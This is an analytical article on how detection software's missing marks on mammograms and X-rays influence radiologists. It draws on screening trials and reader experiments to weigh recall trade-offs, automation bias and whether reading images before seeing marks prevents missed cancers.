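*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports on 54,991 Swedish women. Two radiologists and a deep-learning program each read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall the woman.

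| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per recall | Cancers per flag (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Both radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 | 34% | 28% |

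The comparison that drew attention was between the 22% for software alone and the 3.4% for one radiologist alone. It flatters the software somewhat. The consensus group threw out more than 95% of the flags that came only from the software and kept the most convincing, while it kept 14% of those from a lone radiologist. Counted per flag, the software's advantage is about twofold. (Even that is provisional, because nobody worked up the women whom the group did not recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* notes that the researchers planned to count interval cancers later.)

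The first two rows contain the 623 recalls that the software had not flagged, of which 18 (2.9%) were cancer. Among all the recalls that at least one radiologist had flagged, 17% were cancer, so the absence of a software flag cut the chance of cancer from 17% to about 3%. In the formula, Se was 0.92 and f was 0.42. When the software didn't flag a mammogram, the yield per recall was no better if both radiologists flagged it than if only one did.

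The German results are very similar. In Lehnen and colleagues' study of 15,356 women, the two radiologists also read without seeing the software's output. By subtraction, the consensus meeting recalled 414 women whom the software had not flagged, and 13 of them (3.1%) had cancer, compared with 15.2% for all the recalls that came from the radiologists. Se was about 0.88 and f about 0.31. The meeting did see the software's results, so it may have dropped some of the weaker unflagged findings, which would have raised the 3.1% slightly.

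In both countries, about 3% of unflagged findings that led to a recall were cancer. That is above the 2% ceiling, but the Swedish figure is based on only 18 cancers, so the true rate there could be anywhere from under 2% to about 4.5%.

These figures are also for whole mammograms, but a radiologist has to decide about a particular spot. A program can flag a woman who has cancer because of something other than the cancer. One of the 13 German cancers was in the left breast of a woman whose mammogram got the software's top score because of something in her right breast. Lehnen and colleagues counted that as a miss, but many studies don't check. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, found that only one of seven studies reported errors of location. Sensitivity is therefore probably somewhat lower for individual findings than for whole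 mammograms.

### What the work-ups cost

If the Swedish consensus group had refused to recall anyone the software had not flagged, it would have spared 605 healthy women a recall and delayed the diagnosis of 18 cancers, or about 34 healthy women for each cancer. The German figures are 401 and 13, or about 31 for each cancer. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (2021) describes a retrospective test of the same idea on 2,257 recalled women. Letting the software cancel recalls at its most cautious cut-off would have prevented 30% of the false-positive recalls and lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. That is about 600 women and 17 cancers, or roughly 35 women for each cancer.

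Three different data sets give strikingly similar ratios of unnecessary work-ups avoided to cancers missed. Whether this trade-off is good depends on what happens to the patients in each group.

A recalled woman who turns out to be healthy goes through extra imaging and days or weeks of fear. About one in five American recalls also leads to a recommendation for biopsy, and most of those biopsies would not have found cancer. The 623 unflagged recalls were nearly half of all recalls in the Swedish study, so in a clinic with a fixed number of appointments they would also have delayed work-ups for women whose chance of cancer was ten times as high.

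If a woman with cancer is not recalled, the cancer goes undetected until it causes symptoms or until her next screen, which in England can be three years away. RSNA's *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer* notes that interval cancers have a worse outlook than those found at screening, but that comparison exaggerates the harm of delay. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025) attributes the poorer outcomes to aggressive biology and rapid growth, and a patient with a fast-growing tumour might have done badly even if it had been caught earlier. If the tumour is slow-growing, the delay may do little harm.

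If anything, the evidence suggests that most of the cancers software misses are not the slow kind. Eleven of the 13 German cancers were invasive and four were triple-negative, while every invasive cancer that only the software caught was of a low-risk type. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that in Sweden, counting only invasive cancers lowered the yield of software-only recalls from 22% to 13%, but lowered the yield of recalls by a lone radiologist only from 3.4% to 3.07%. So nearly all the cancers that a lone radiologist caught were invasive.

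The work-ups look worth doing at about 30 false alarms per cancer, with cancers like these. They are much less clearly worth doing at 95 per cancer, the ratio equivalent to the 1% in the first worked example.

The strong rule, which requires a work-up for every suspicious finding, would be far more burdensome than the weak rule. In the Swedish study, the radiologists flagged 2,487 mammograms that the software did not, and the consensus group dismissed 1,864 of them. Also recalling the women whose mammograms were dismissed would have raised the programme's recall rate from about 2.5% to 5.8%.

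### Should a radiologist use the information anyway?

The same Swedish figures provide the best argument against even the weak rule. A missing mark cut the chance of cancer by a factor of six. If a comparison with an earlier mammogram were that informative, nobody would tell radiologists to disregard it. With the Swedish Se and f, a missing mark lowers the suspicion for a typical American recall from the 5% prior to 0.8%, well under the ceiling. On those numbers, the rule would require a radiologist to recall 130 healthy women for each cancer, despite having evidence that could spare them.

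The rule also means that the software can only raise the recall rate, because marks can add recalls but missing marks can never cancel any. Ciatto and colleagues counted the software's effect this way because its makers intended it to be used like that, and recalls of healthy women in their test rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. A programme may do better if it also lets missing marks lower suspicion. In Denmark, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, false positives fell by about a third after the switch to AI-assisted reading, while detection rose.

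This reasoning is correct but hard to apply, because the radiologist rarely knows Se or f for the lesion she is looking at, and the figures she is likely to have seen are the wrong ones to use.

Negative predictive value is the most misleading measure here. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a figure of 99.8% to 99.9% for Transpara on 2D screening mammograms, so a woman the software doesn't flag almost certainly doesn't have cancer if nobody has found anything suspicious. But only about 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, and a program that never flagged anyone would score 99.4%. Once a radiologist has seen something suspicious, the woman's prior probability of cancer is much higher. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025) covers women whose findings had already led to a needle biopsy, and 4.5% of those with a low Transpara score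 had cancer. The paper still suggests that a low score could justify waiting on some small, round calcifications instead of taking a biopsy. That may be correct for those calcifications, but 4.5% is more than twice the maximum risk BI-RADS allows for waiting.

We can't assume the Swedish numbers hold elsewhere either. Swedish radiologists recall few women, and the cancers they catch may be the more obvious ones, which software also detects easily. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (2024) reports on a setting where radiologists recalled 22.5% of women. The software there flagged 79 of the 100 cancers that the radiologists found, compared with 92 in the Swedish data. With Se at 0.79, the 5% suspicion falls only to about 1.8%, which is too close to the ceiling to be decisive.

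Device labels help a little. The FDA's special controls, as reproduced in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, require results broken down by factors such as lesion characteristics. A radiologist could look up the sensitivity for masses, but not for a 7 mm density with blurred edges on one view, and the controls don't require f. The few estimates of f vary, with 0.42 in Sweden and 0.31 in Germany. It must also vary with the finding, since *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) found that calcifications dominated the software's false alarms. In an American study of tomosynthesis covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), only 13% of false positives were common to software and radiologists, and in 25 of those 71 shared cases the two had flagged different findings.

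Better software output could meet part of this objection. A missing mark alone doesn't show how far below the threshold a finding scored. Eight of the 13 cancers that Transpara missed in Germany scored 9 out of 10, one step short of a flag, and a radiologist who saw that score would hardly have been reassured. MammoScreen goes some way toward addressing this by scoring each finding. Researchers in the Netherlands have tried letting software decide alone only when its measure of uncertainty is low. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes only one cancer found at screening that this method would have missed. But scores can also mislead, since three of the four triple-negative cancers among the German cases scored 7, 6 and 2.

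Another reason for caution about letting a missing mark cancel a recall is that doing so would initially hide the software's misses. The Swedish and German values of Se could be measured only because the consensus groups recalled hundreds of women whom the software had not flagged, and found cancers among them. If a clinic stopped recalling such women, its software's apparent sensitivity would rise towards 100%, because the software would have marked almost every cancer the clinic diagnosed at screening. The clinic's figures would seem to justify the policy until the missed cancers turned up later, as interval cancers or at the next screen.

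## What a missing mark does to the reader

How radiologists should respond to a missing mark depends on numbers they rarely have, so it matters how they respond without them. Researchers have studied this mostly by having people read the same images with and without detection software and counting how many of the unmarked cancers they catch each time.

When the software's marks are visible, a radiologist may search less of the image, which the read-first rule is meant to prevent, or dismiss a suspicious finding because it is unmarked, which the unmarked-finding rule forbids. Most experiments can't distinguish these effects because they record only the final decision, which is "no recall" whether she never saw the cancer or saw it and dismissed it.

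### Cancers on blank mammograms

A British trial tested ImageChecker with 50 film readers: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers (who also read mammograms in Britain) and 5 breast clinicians. Each read 180 cases with and without the marks, and on average the marks made no difference. But the software had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how a miss affects a reader. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a set of 60 cases with many more misses for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The software had missed 20 of the set's 30 cancers, placing marks only in the wrong spots on 11 and no marks on the other 9.

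Twenty readers from the trial read this set with the software's output and caught 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cancers were too hard to detect, the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers, who caught 68% without the software.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions by other readers without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% | −9 |
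| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% | +5 |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% | +6 |

The nine cancers on blank mammograms were hard for everyone, but readers with the software caught fewer than half as many of them.

A serious weakness of this comparison is that the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers without the software also did better on the correctly marked cancers, where marks should have helped the other group, and they recalled slightly more healthy women. Perhaps they were more willing to recall women in general. If that explains the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers, subtracting those 9 points from the other gaps leaves 16 of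 the 25 points on mammograms with no marks, and only 4 of the 13 points on those with marks in the wrong places.

Some of the cancers were probably also invisible on the films. Six experienced readers re-examined the films, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their ratings to exclude six cancers as undetectable. Anyone who recalled one of those women probably did so because of something else on the film. Without those six cancers, the gap on blank mammograms was still 21 percentage points (33% against 54%).

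An unmarked mammogram did more damage than one with misplaced marks because the readers had learned from the earlier trial that unmarked mammograms were usually normal. ImageChecker marked most normal mammograms, so an unmarked one stood out. Each 60-case set in that trial had contained six to eleven unmarked normal mammograms and only one or two unmarked cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked mammograms were cancers, and the researchers had deliberately not warned the readers.

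Some of the readers did not notice that the software's sensitivity had dropped, so they could hardly allow for it. Only ten of the twenty returned the final questionnaire, but four of those ten thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before. Five thought the marks had been more useful than in the trial, because there were fewer distracting ones.

### A smaller loss in an American sample

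Alberdi and colleagues chose cases on which the software had done badly. Stephen Taplin and his colleagues (2006) drew theirs from more than 56,000 screening mammograms taken at Group Health, a health system in Seattle. Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* reports that nineteen radiologists each read 341 mammograms with and without CADe. Some of the women had stayed free of cancer for two years, and others had developed it in the first or second year.

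The software made almost no difference to how often radiologists caught the visible cancers it marked. For cancers diagnosed within a year, they caught 82.7% of the marked ones without the software and 83.1% with it, according to the clinical news site Patient Care. They caught 37.4% of the unmarked ones without the software and only 30.1% with it, a drop of about one-fifth. The same radiologists read the same mammograms both ways, so a difference between two groups of readers can't explain the result, as it might in the British study.

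The radiologists' specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall, also rose with the software, from 72% to 75%. The British results show the same pattern, with a statistically significant improvement only for normal cases with no marks. This looks more like a higher threshold for recalling any woman with an unmarked mammogram, whether or not she has cancer, than like carelessness.

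Taplin similarly told Medical Xpress that the radiologists may have been deferring to the software's interpretation over their own, although its creators say they should not. He and his co-authors recommended training radiologists on the kinds of lesions the software tends to leave unmarked, such as masses, asymmetries and architectural distortions.

### Readers who rely on the marks and readers who don't

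An average change of zero can mean that every reader ignored the marks, or that the marks helped some readers and hurt others. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data from the 50-reader British trial to find out which had happened. The trial suited this purpose because every reader had seen every case with and without the marks, in random order.

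The researchers measured each cancer's difficulty and each reader's skill without the software. Difficulty was the share of readers who missed the cancer, and skill was sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Somebody who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without the marks, and calculated the difference.

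The results suggested where to divide the readers and the cancers. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers caught slightly more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 extra catches in nearly 2,000 readings. The six most skilled readers caught fewer of the 15 harder cancers with it, a loss of 14.5 points, or about 13 catches in 90 readings.

The loss among the best readers is alarming but uncertain. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing the data and present the analysis as exploratory. They also picked the six best readers by their scores without the software, so some of the six had probably had a lucky session and would have done worse in another one even without the software. They reply that skill on their scale was only weakly related to sensitivity. This is only partly reassuring because, without the software, the six had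 caught 40% of the hard cancers and the other readers 29%. If this lead was all luck, it could account for 11 points of the 14.5-point loss.

It is also unclear whether missing marks caused the loss. The software had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 hard cancers, so most of the lost detections probably involved unmarked ones. But when the researchers analysed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, the best readers' loss was not significant for either group. An earlier analysis of the same trial suggested the opposite effect of skill. At a 2008 conference covered by AuntMinnieEurope, Alberdi reported that better readers were less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks.

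The three-reader experiment with chest X-rays shows more clearly how an average can mislead. Of its 120 X-rays with a nodule, 96 had a correct box, 12 had no box and 12 had a box only in the wrong place. The table gives the number of nodules each radiologist found, calculated from the percentages Matsumoto and colleagues report.

| Radiologist | 96 nodules with a correct box: without boxes → with | 24 nodules without one: without boxes → with | All 120: without boxes → with |
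|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 → 80 | 14 → 17 | 81 → 97 |
| 2 | 79 → 95 | 16 → 2 | 95 → 97 |
| 3 | 61 → 82 | 11 → 13 | 72 → 95 |

With computer-aided detection (CAD), the second radiologist found almost every nodule that had a correct box and almost none of the others, including none of the twelve where the only box was in the wrong place. This difference does not appear in the totals, which show only that the boxes helped a little. On normal X-rays, the absence of a box helped the radiologist. Of the 48 normal X-rays that CAD left unmarked, the radiologist read 31 correctly without CAD and 47 with it.

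Everyone read with the boxes first, so practice may have raised their scores when they later read without them. But practice can't explain why one radiologist lost 14 unmarked nodules and the other two lost none. The researchers had told all three that the software had a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%.

### Searching less or dismissing more

Eye-tracking studies have not settled whether readers miss unmarked cancers because they look at less of the image. With software support, readers looked at less in Gommers and colleagues' mammography study but more in Matsumoto and colleagues' chest X-ray study, where even the second radiologist went from viewing 47% of the lungs to 53%. The chest X-ray figures come from images with a correct box, so they are poor evidence of how people search without one.

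*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) summarises several laboratory experiments which suggest that marks draw attention away from the rest of an image. Drew and colleagues (2020) and Kunar and colleagues (2017) found that people missed more targets when the software failed to mark them than when there was no software. Kunar and Watson (2023) found that marks drew attention even when people had been told to ignore them. People searched more thoroughly when the experimenters described the software as less accurate, which suggests that being frank with readers about what the software misses would help more than telling them to ignore it.

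Patterson and Kunar tested what happens when there are no marks to catch the eye. They trained 152 students to recognise a cancer on a mammogram. Each student then judged 300 images, including 30 into which the researchers had pasted a cancer. The software showed a short message beside the image, such as "Cancer Present", without giving a location. It flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 normal images. Half the students saw no message beside unflagged images, and the other half saw a message that cancer was absent or unlikely.

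Across the four versions of the experiment, the students missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them. There were no marks to draw their eyes to the wrong place. The difference was much larger when the software displayed an explicit negative message than when it displayed no message. VisiRad XR, a chest X-ray program, uses the format that did worse, displaying "No Nodules/Masses Found".

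The researchers also used signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can tell cancer from normal tissue and how much evidence they want before reporting a cancer. Overall, the students were about equally good at telling the two apart whether or not the software had flagged the image, but they wanted considerably more evidence when it had not. This pattern is better explained by people dismissing what they see when a flag is missing than by their failing to look.

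In one of the study's four versions, where the software displayed either "Cancer Likely" or nothing, the students missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. Nobody in the study read without software, so the comparison can't separate the help from a correct message from the harm caused by its absence.

Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of error in radiologists and other professional readers. They thought that some had paid less attention to mammograms without marks, and that others had seen an abnormality but reinterpreted it because it was unmarked. Their reanalysis of the 50-reader trial supports the second explanation. Readers who had been unsure about a normal case without the software tended to move towards "no recall" when they saw it with the software. Some of that shift could be chance, since a reader's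 decision on the same case differed between sessions 28% of the time.

For the 2008 conference presentation, the group compiled a database of 5,839 reports on individual findings from the readers' original notes. A mark made readers more likely to note a spot, as its designers intended, but it also unintentionally made them more suspicious of the spot. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a radiologist in the audience objected that raising suspicion "is exactly what CAD is for". If radiologists use marks this way, they will naturally take a missing one as reassurance, because a mark can't be evidence for cancer unless its absence is at least weak evidence against it.

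The same notes show that in 13.5% of the recalls, the reader had recalled a woman with cancer because of some other spot. All the studies that count only recalls treat such a recall as a success, even though the reader had not identified the cancer.

### Does a warning help?

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested something very close to the unmarked-finding rule, though with treatment decisions instead of marks on an image. In the experiment, 259 American clinicians read cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of them. A program estimated how likely each condition was.

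All the clinicians first assessed three cases without the program. One randomly chosen group then saw all its predictions, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message saying that the model "defers to you". Clinicians in this group could not continue until they ticked a statement that the program might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

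| On the conditions in question | No program | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated for a condition they did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients not treated for a condition they had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought overtreatment back to where it had been without the program, but did not reduce undertreatment. Clinicians who saw no prediction for a condition left it untreated as often as those who saw a wrong one, even though they had just confirmed that the missing prediction meant nothing. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may still have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or that the conditions the program did score may have come to mind more easily.

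Both could happen with marks on a mammogram. The comparison isn't exact, because a message that the program is deferring is more noticeable than a missing mark and came after a reminder to think independently. If the message had that effect despite the reminder, a sentence in a manual that a radiologist read months ago in training is unlikely to work better than the reminder did.

Experience with decision-support software may reduce the undertreatment that occurs when a program withholds its predictions. Among clinicians who had used such software before, undertreatment was only 2 points higher when the program withheld its predictions than when there was no program, compared with 13 points higher among those who had not. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with software may not explain the difference.

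Experience protects radiologists much less when the software gives an explicit wrong answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested BI-RADS scores and deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct score 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell even further among inexperienced radiologists. However, the experiment did not test missing marks.

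### When the losses outweigh the gains

Software can make some readers miss unmarked cancers and still be worth using, if it helps them catch enough of the marked ones. A handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describes the problem as balancing potential gain for some patients against damage to others. For cancers alone, the balance is easy to write down:

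net change in sensitivity = s·g − (1 − s)·d

Here s is the share of cancers that the software marks, g is the increase in the share of marked cancers that readers catch, and d is the decrease in the share of unmarked cancers that they catch.

If the software marks 88 of 100 cancers and the marks raise readers' sensitivity for those by 5 percentage points, readers find 4.4 more cancers. Their sensitivity for the 12 unmarked cancers would have to fall by about 37 points to cancel that gain. If the software marks only 60 of the 100, the same 5-point increase adds 3 cancers, and a fall of 7.5 points on the other 40 would cancel it.

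Taplin's results help us judge how realistic these losses are. The radiologists in his study caught 37.4% of the unmarked cancers without the software, so a loss of 37 points would mean missing practically all of them. Sensitive software that adds 5 points on marked cancers is therefore fairly safe from a net loss. But he measured a loss of 7.3 points, which is almost exactly enough to cancel the gain from software that marks 60% of cancers.

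But Taplin's radiologists gained only 0.4 points on marked cancers, not 5. At that gain, software that marks 88% of cancers does more harm than good once readers lose about 3 points on the unmarked ones. With Taplin's figures for both the gain (g) and the loss (d), the software would have to mark about 95% of visible cancers to break even.

Therefore g matters as much as the more worrying d, and it may have been close to zero for the older programs. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013) compares ordinary marks with an interactive display, which readers could consult about a spot while deciding what it was. On a scale that rewards finding the right spot without too many false alarms, readers scored 0.57 without software and no better with ordinary marks, but 0.62 with the interactive display. Readers seem to have needed more help judging spots than finding them. The interactive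 display also avoids part of the problem of missing marks, because a reader who asks about a suspicious spot gets an answer about it.

An average value of s can be misleading too. In the 50-reader trial, the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Povyakalo and colleagues see this overlap between human and software errors as a weakness in a tool that is supposed to catch what people miss. For the harder cancers, s was only 0.27, so a loss of about 2 points on the unmarked ones would have cancelled a 5-point gain on the marked ones.

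The formula leaves out healthy women, and including them makes the missing marks look better. Taplin's radiologists wrongly recalled 28% of the women without cancer when they read without the software and 25% with it, a reduction of about a tenth. In ordinary American screening, where radiologists recall about 77 healthy women per 1,000, the same proportional reduction would spare about 8. Suppose there are 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, all of them visible. If the software leaves 40% unmarked, a 7.3-point loss would mean missing about 0.2 of a cancer. That is some 40 healthy women spared for each cancer missed, and if the software leaves only 12% unmarked it is more than 140. (This assumes that habits from a test carry over to a clinic, which they may not.)

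These ratios are no worse than the roughly 30 to 1 at which recalling women for unmarked findings still looked worthwhile in Sweden and Germany, and the higher one is much better. So some of the apparent harm in the experiments may be readers making reasonable use of a missing mark. The second chest X-ray radiologist, who found 2 of 24 unmarked nodules, was plainly not using missing marks reasonably.

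### From test sets to clinics

None of these experiments took place under normal screening conditions. Half the cases in the British follow-up set and a tenth of the students' images contained cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in a clinic. Patterson and Kunar note that people searching for something rare stop sooner and want more evidence before they report it, which could make a missing mark more harmful in practice than in a test. But the software in the British set missed two-thirds of the cancers, far more than it would in a clinic, and the readers still expected it to perform like the software they knew. The size of the loss in that study is therefore probably exaggerated, even if the mechanism is real.

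The students were also poor substitutes for radiologists. They saw one image at a time, had no earlier mammograms to compare, and had learned what a cancer looks like from a short training session. With so little knowledge of their own, they had more reason to follow the software. Taplin's results indicate that the software can influence radiologists too. Povyakalo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2001) in which incorrect output appeared to bias radiologists reading mammograms under different cueing conditions.

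Other studies of practising radiologists have found little effect. Radiologists reading digital mammograms rarely changed their decisions after turning on the marks. In a study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers had two months of training with ImageChecker and wrote down their findings before opening the marks. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that missing marks had not misled the readers, citing as evidence that they had recalled 29 of the 193 women whose cancers had no correct mark.

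The 29 recalls show that readers sometimes kept to their own judgement, but not how often they gave it up, because nobody in that study made a final decision without the marks. The published counts also show a pattern similar to the British one. When a cancer had no correct mark but there were marks elsewhere on the mammogram, readers recalled about 25% of the women (21 of 85), compared with 7% (8 of 108) when there were no marks at all. Much of this difference may have a cause other than the readers' reactions, since many of the mammograms dated from years before the diagnosis, and a breast with nothing for the software to mark may also have had little for a person to see.

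All the mammography experiments that measured the effect of missing marks used programs from before deep learning. One such program, ImageChecker, left only about a third of normal mammograms unmarked at its middle setting. The deep-learning program in the Swedish study flagged about 5% of all women, so a radiologist who saw its output would find about 95% of mammograms unmarked. An unmarked mammogram might be less persuasive when it is so common. But because so few unmarked mammograms would contain cancer, a radiologist could also go for weeks without seeing a cancer that the software had missed, and each unmarked mammogram that turned out to be normal would give her another reason to trust the next one.

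## Whether reading first prevents misses

How well the read-first rule keeps a radiologist from trusting the software too much depends partly on whether she must also record her first opinion. Radiologists recorded theirs in most of the studies that tested the rule.

### What a first reading can and cannot do

With the marks off, nothing on the screen draws the radiologist's attention to one part of the breast over another, so she is as likely to notice a cancer that the software will leave unmarked as an equally visible one that it will mark. She also has to judge whatever she finds without knowing whether it has a mark.

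Recording the radiologist's judgement before the marks appear makes later changes visible. Suppose the workstation stores "recall, left breast", the marks then appear with none on the left, and the final report says "no recall". An auditor can find that case and ask what changed. The radiologist may have had a good reason, such as comparison with an old mammogram. But the auditor needs to check only the reversed decisions, not every normal report.

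Requiring radiologists to read the images before they see the software's marks does not ensure that they read carefully. A radiologist who knows that the marks are one click away can comply fully by glancing at the images for ten seconds, recording "normal" and leaving the searching to the software.

Some reversals also don't appear in the record. A radiologist who half suspects a faint density may leave it out of her first entry while she waits to see whether the software marks it. If it doesn't, she records "normal" both times. She is most likely to do this with borderline findings, where a missing mark matters most.

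### Cancers added and cancers left unmarked

Three early American studies used the read-first order in ordinary screening. Radiologists gave an opinion on each mammogram, looked at the marks, and could then recall more women. *Screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001) describes screening at a community centre in Texas. *Sensitivity of Noncommercial Computer-aided Detection System for Mammographic Breast Cancer Detection* (Helvie, Hadjiiski and colleagues, 2004) tested a non-commercial program with 13 radiologists at two academic institutions. *Screening mammograms* (Morton, Whaley and colleagues, 2006) was the largest of the three. The breakdown of the cancers in Freer and Ulissey's study comes from Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*.

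| Study | Size | Cancers found before the marks | Cancers added by the marks | Recalls added by the marks | Cancers left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey | 12,860 women | 41 | 8 | about 150 | 9 |
| Helvie and colleagues | 2,389 women | 10 | 1 | 34 | 1 |
| Morton and colleagues | 21,349 mammograms | 105 | 8 | 199 | 27 |

The added recalls were reasonably productive. In Morton and colleagues' study, 4.0% of them were cancer, compared with 5.0% of the recalls from the first reading. The radiologists rejected most of the marks. In Freer and Ulissey's study they rejected 97.4%, according to Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009) in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

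The last column matters more for the two rules. The software left unmarked 37 cancers that the radiologists had found before turning the marks on, more than twice the 17 that the marks added. If the radiologists had then dropped half of the 37 because the software had not marked them, they would have found fewer cancers with the software than without it. If they had dropped a fifth, about the loss that Taplin measured, the gain of 17 would have shrunk to about 10.

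These studies can't show whether reading first prevents complacency, because they measure the benefit of the marks from the first reading onwards. If the radiologist searches less carefully because a check is coming, the starting point drops, and the marks get the credit for cancers she would otherwise have found herself. The size of the effect is easy to work out:

reported gain = s × a × (1 − c) / c

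Suppose 100 women each have a visible cancer, the software marks 80% of the cancers that a radiologist misses in her first reading, and she acts on half of those marks. A careful radiologist catches 80 cancers in the first reading and 8 more after seeing the marks, for a total of 88, and a study would report a 10% gain. A complacent one catches 70 and then 12 more, for a total of 82, and a study would report a 17% gain. The software looks more useful with the complacent radiologist, even though she misses six more cancers.

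The reported gains vary a lot. Freer and Ulissey found 19.5% more cancers with ImageChecker in Texas, while AuntMinnie's *Paper: R2 CAD boosts cancer detection* reports a 7.4% increase with the same product at Stanford. Less thorough first readings in Texas could explain the gap, but so could chance, since Freer and Ulissey's figure is based on eight additional cancers.

One finding suggests that the studies changed the first reading in the opposite direction. The radiologists in Helvie and colleagues' study recalled 14.4% of the women before seeing any marks, a rate 31% higher than for cases outside the study. Radiologists who know that somebody will compare their first opinion with a computer's may search harder, or they may just recall more women to be safe. A first reading in a study may therefore not resemble an unrecorded one in a busy clinic.

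Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, defends the sequential design and thinks that comparisons between separate groups of women are misleading. In his example, a centre finds 800 cancers a year, and another 200 screened women are diagnosed after a negative mammogram, so its sensitivity is 80%. Software then helps it find 100 more cancers that would otherwise have waited for a later screen. That is 12.5% more cancers, but measured sensitivity rises only to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. The original 80% did not count those 100 cancers as missed, and including them would have lowered it to 72.7%.

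He is right about that arithmetic, and it matters when interpreting the results of whole screening programmes. But his confidence in the sequential design assumes that the first reading is as good as one by someone who has no software at all, which is what a sceptic doubts.

AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice* describes a hospital practice in San Francisco, with data from more than 100,000 mammograms. The radiologists credited the software's marks with 9 of 341 cancers, while the software left 34 unmarked. The practice found 3.2 cancers per 1,000 women both before and after it introduced the software. A count of 341 cancers would vary by about 18 through chance alone, which could hide a real gain of nine, so the unchanged rate doesn't show that weaker first readings cancelled the gain.

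Reading first could also fail by making the marks useless. Elodia Cole and her colleagues had 29 radiologists read digital mammograms without and then with one of two commercial programs. Yee (2014), in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, reports that few readers caught more cancers with the marks and that readers rarely changed their decisions. Yet on digital mammograms from the trial that supplied the cases, one of the programs marked 119 of 161 cancers, while the trial's own radiologists had caught 69. The program also placed more than two false marks per case, which must have made the correct ones easier to dismiss. Radiologists who hardly ever change their decisions won't be misled by a missing mark, but they also get very little help from the marks that do appear.

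### Marks afterwards or marks from the start

To isolate the effect of the reading order, the same radiologists have to read the same cases both ways. Beyer and colleagues (2007) had four radiologists look for lung nodules on 50 chest CT scans. In one session the marks were on from the start. In another, a median of 14 weeks later, the radiologists read each scan unaided and then turned the marks on. These are the results for nodules at least 4 mm across:

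| Reading | Sensitivity | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 68% | 294 seconds |
| Marks from the start | 68% | 274 seconds |
| Marks after a full reading | 75% | 337 seconds |

With the marks on from the start, the radiologists saved 20 seconds and found no more nodules than they did unaided. The marks must have helped with some nodules, so the radiologists were probably missing others that they would have found on their own. Reading first took about a minute longer than reading with the marks on and raised sensitivity by 7 points. Having seen the scans before may have helped the radiologists a little in the later session, though they were unlikely to remember many nodules after 14 weeks.

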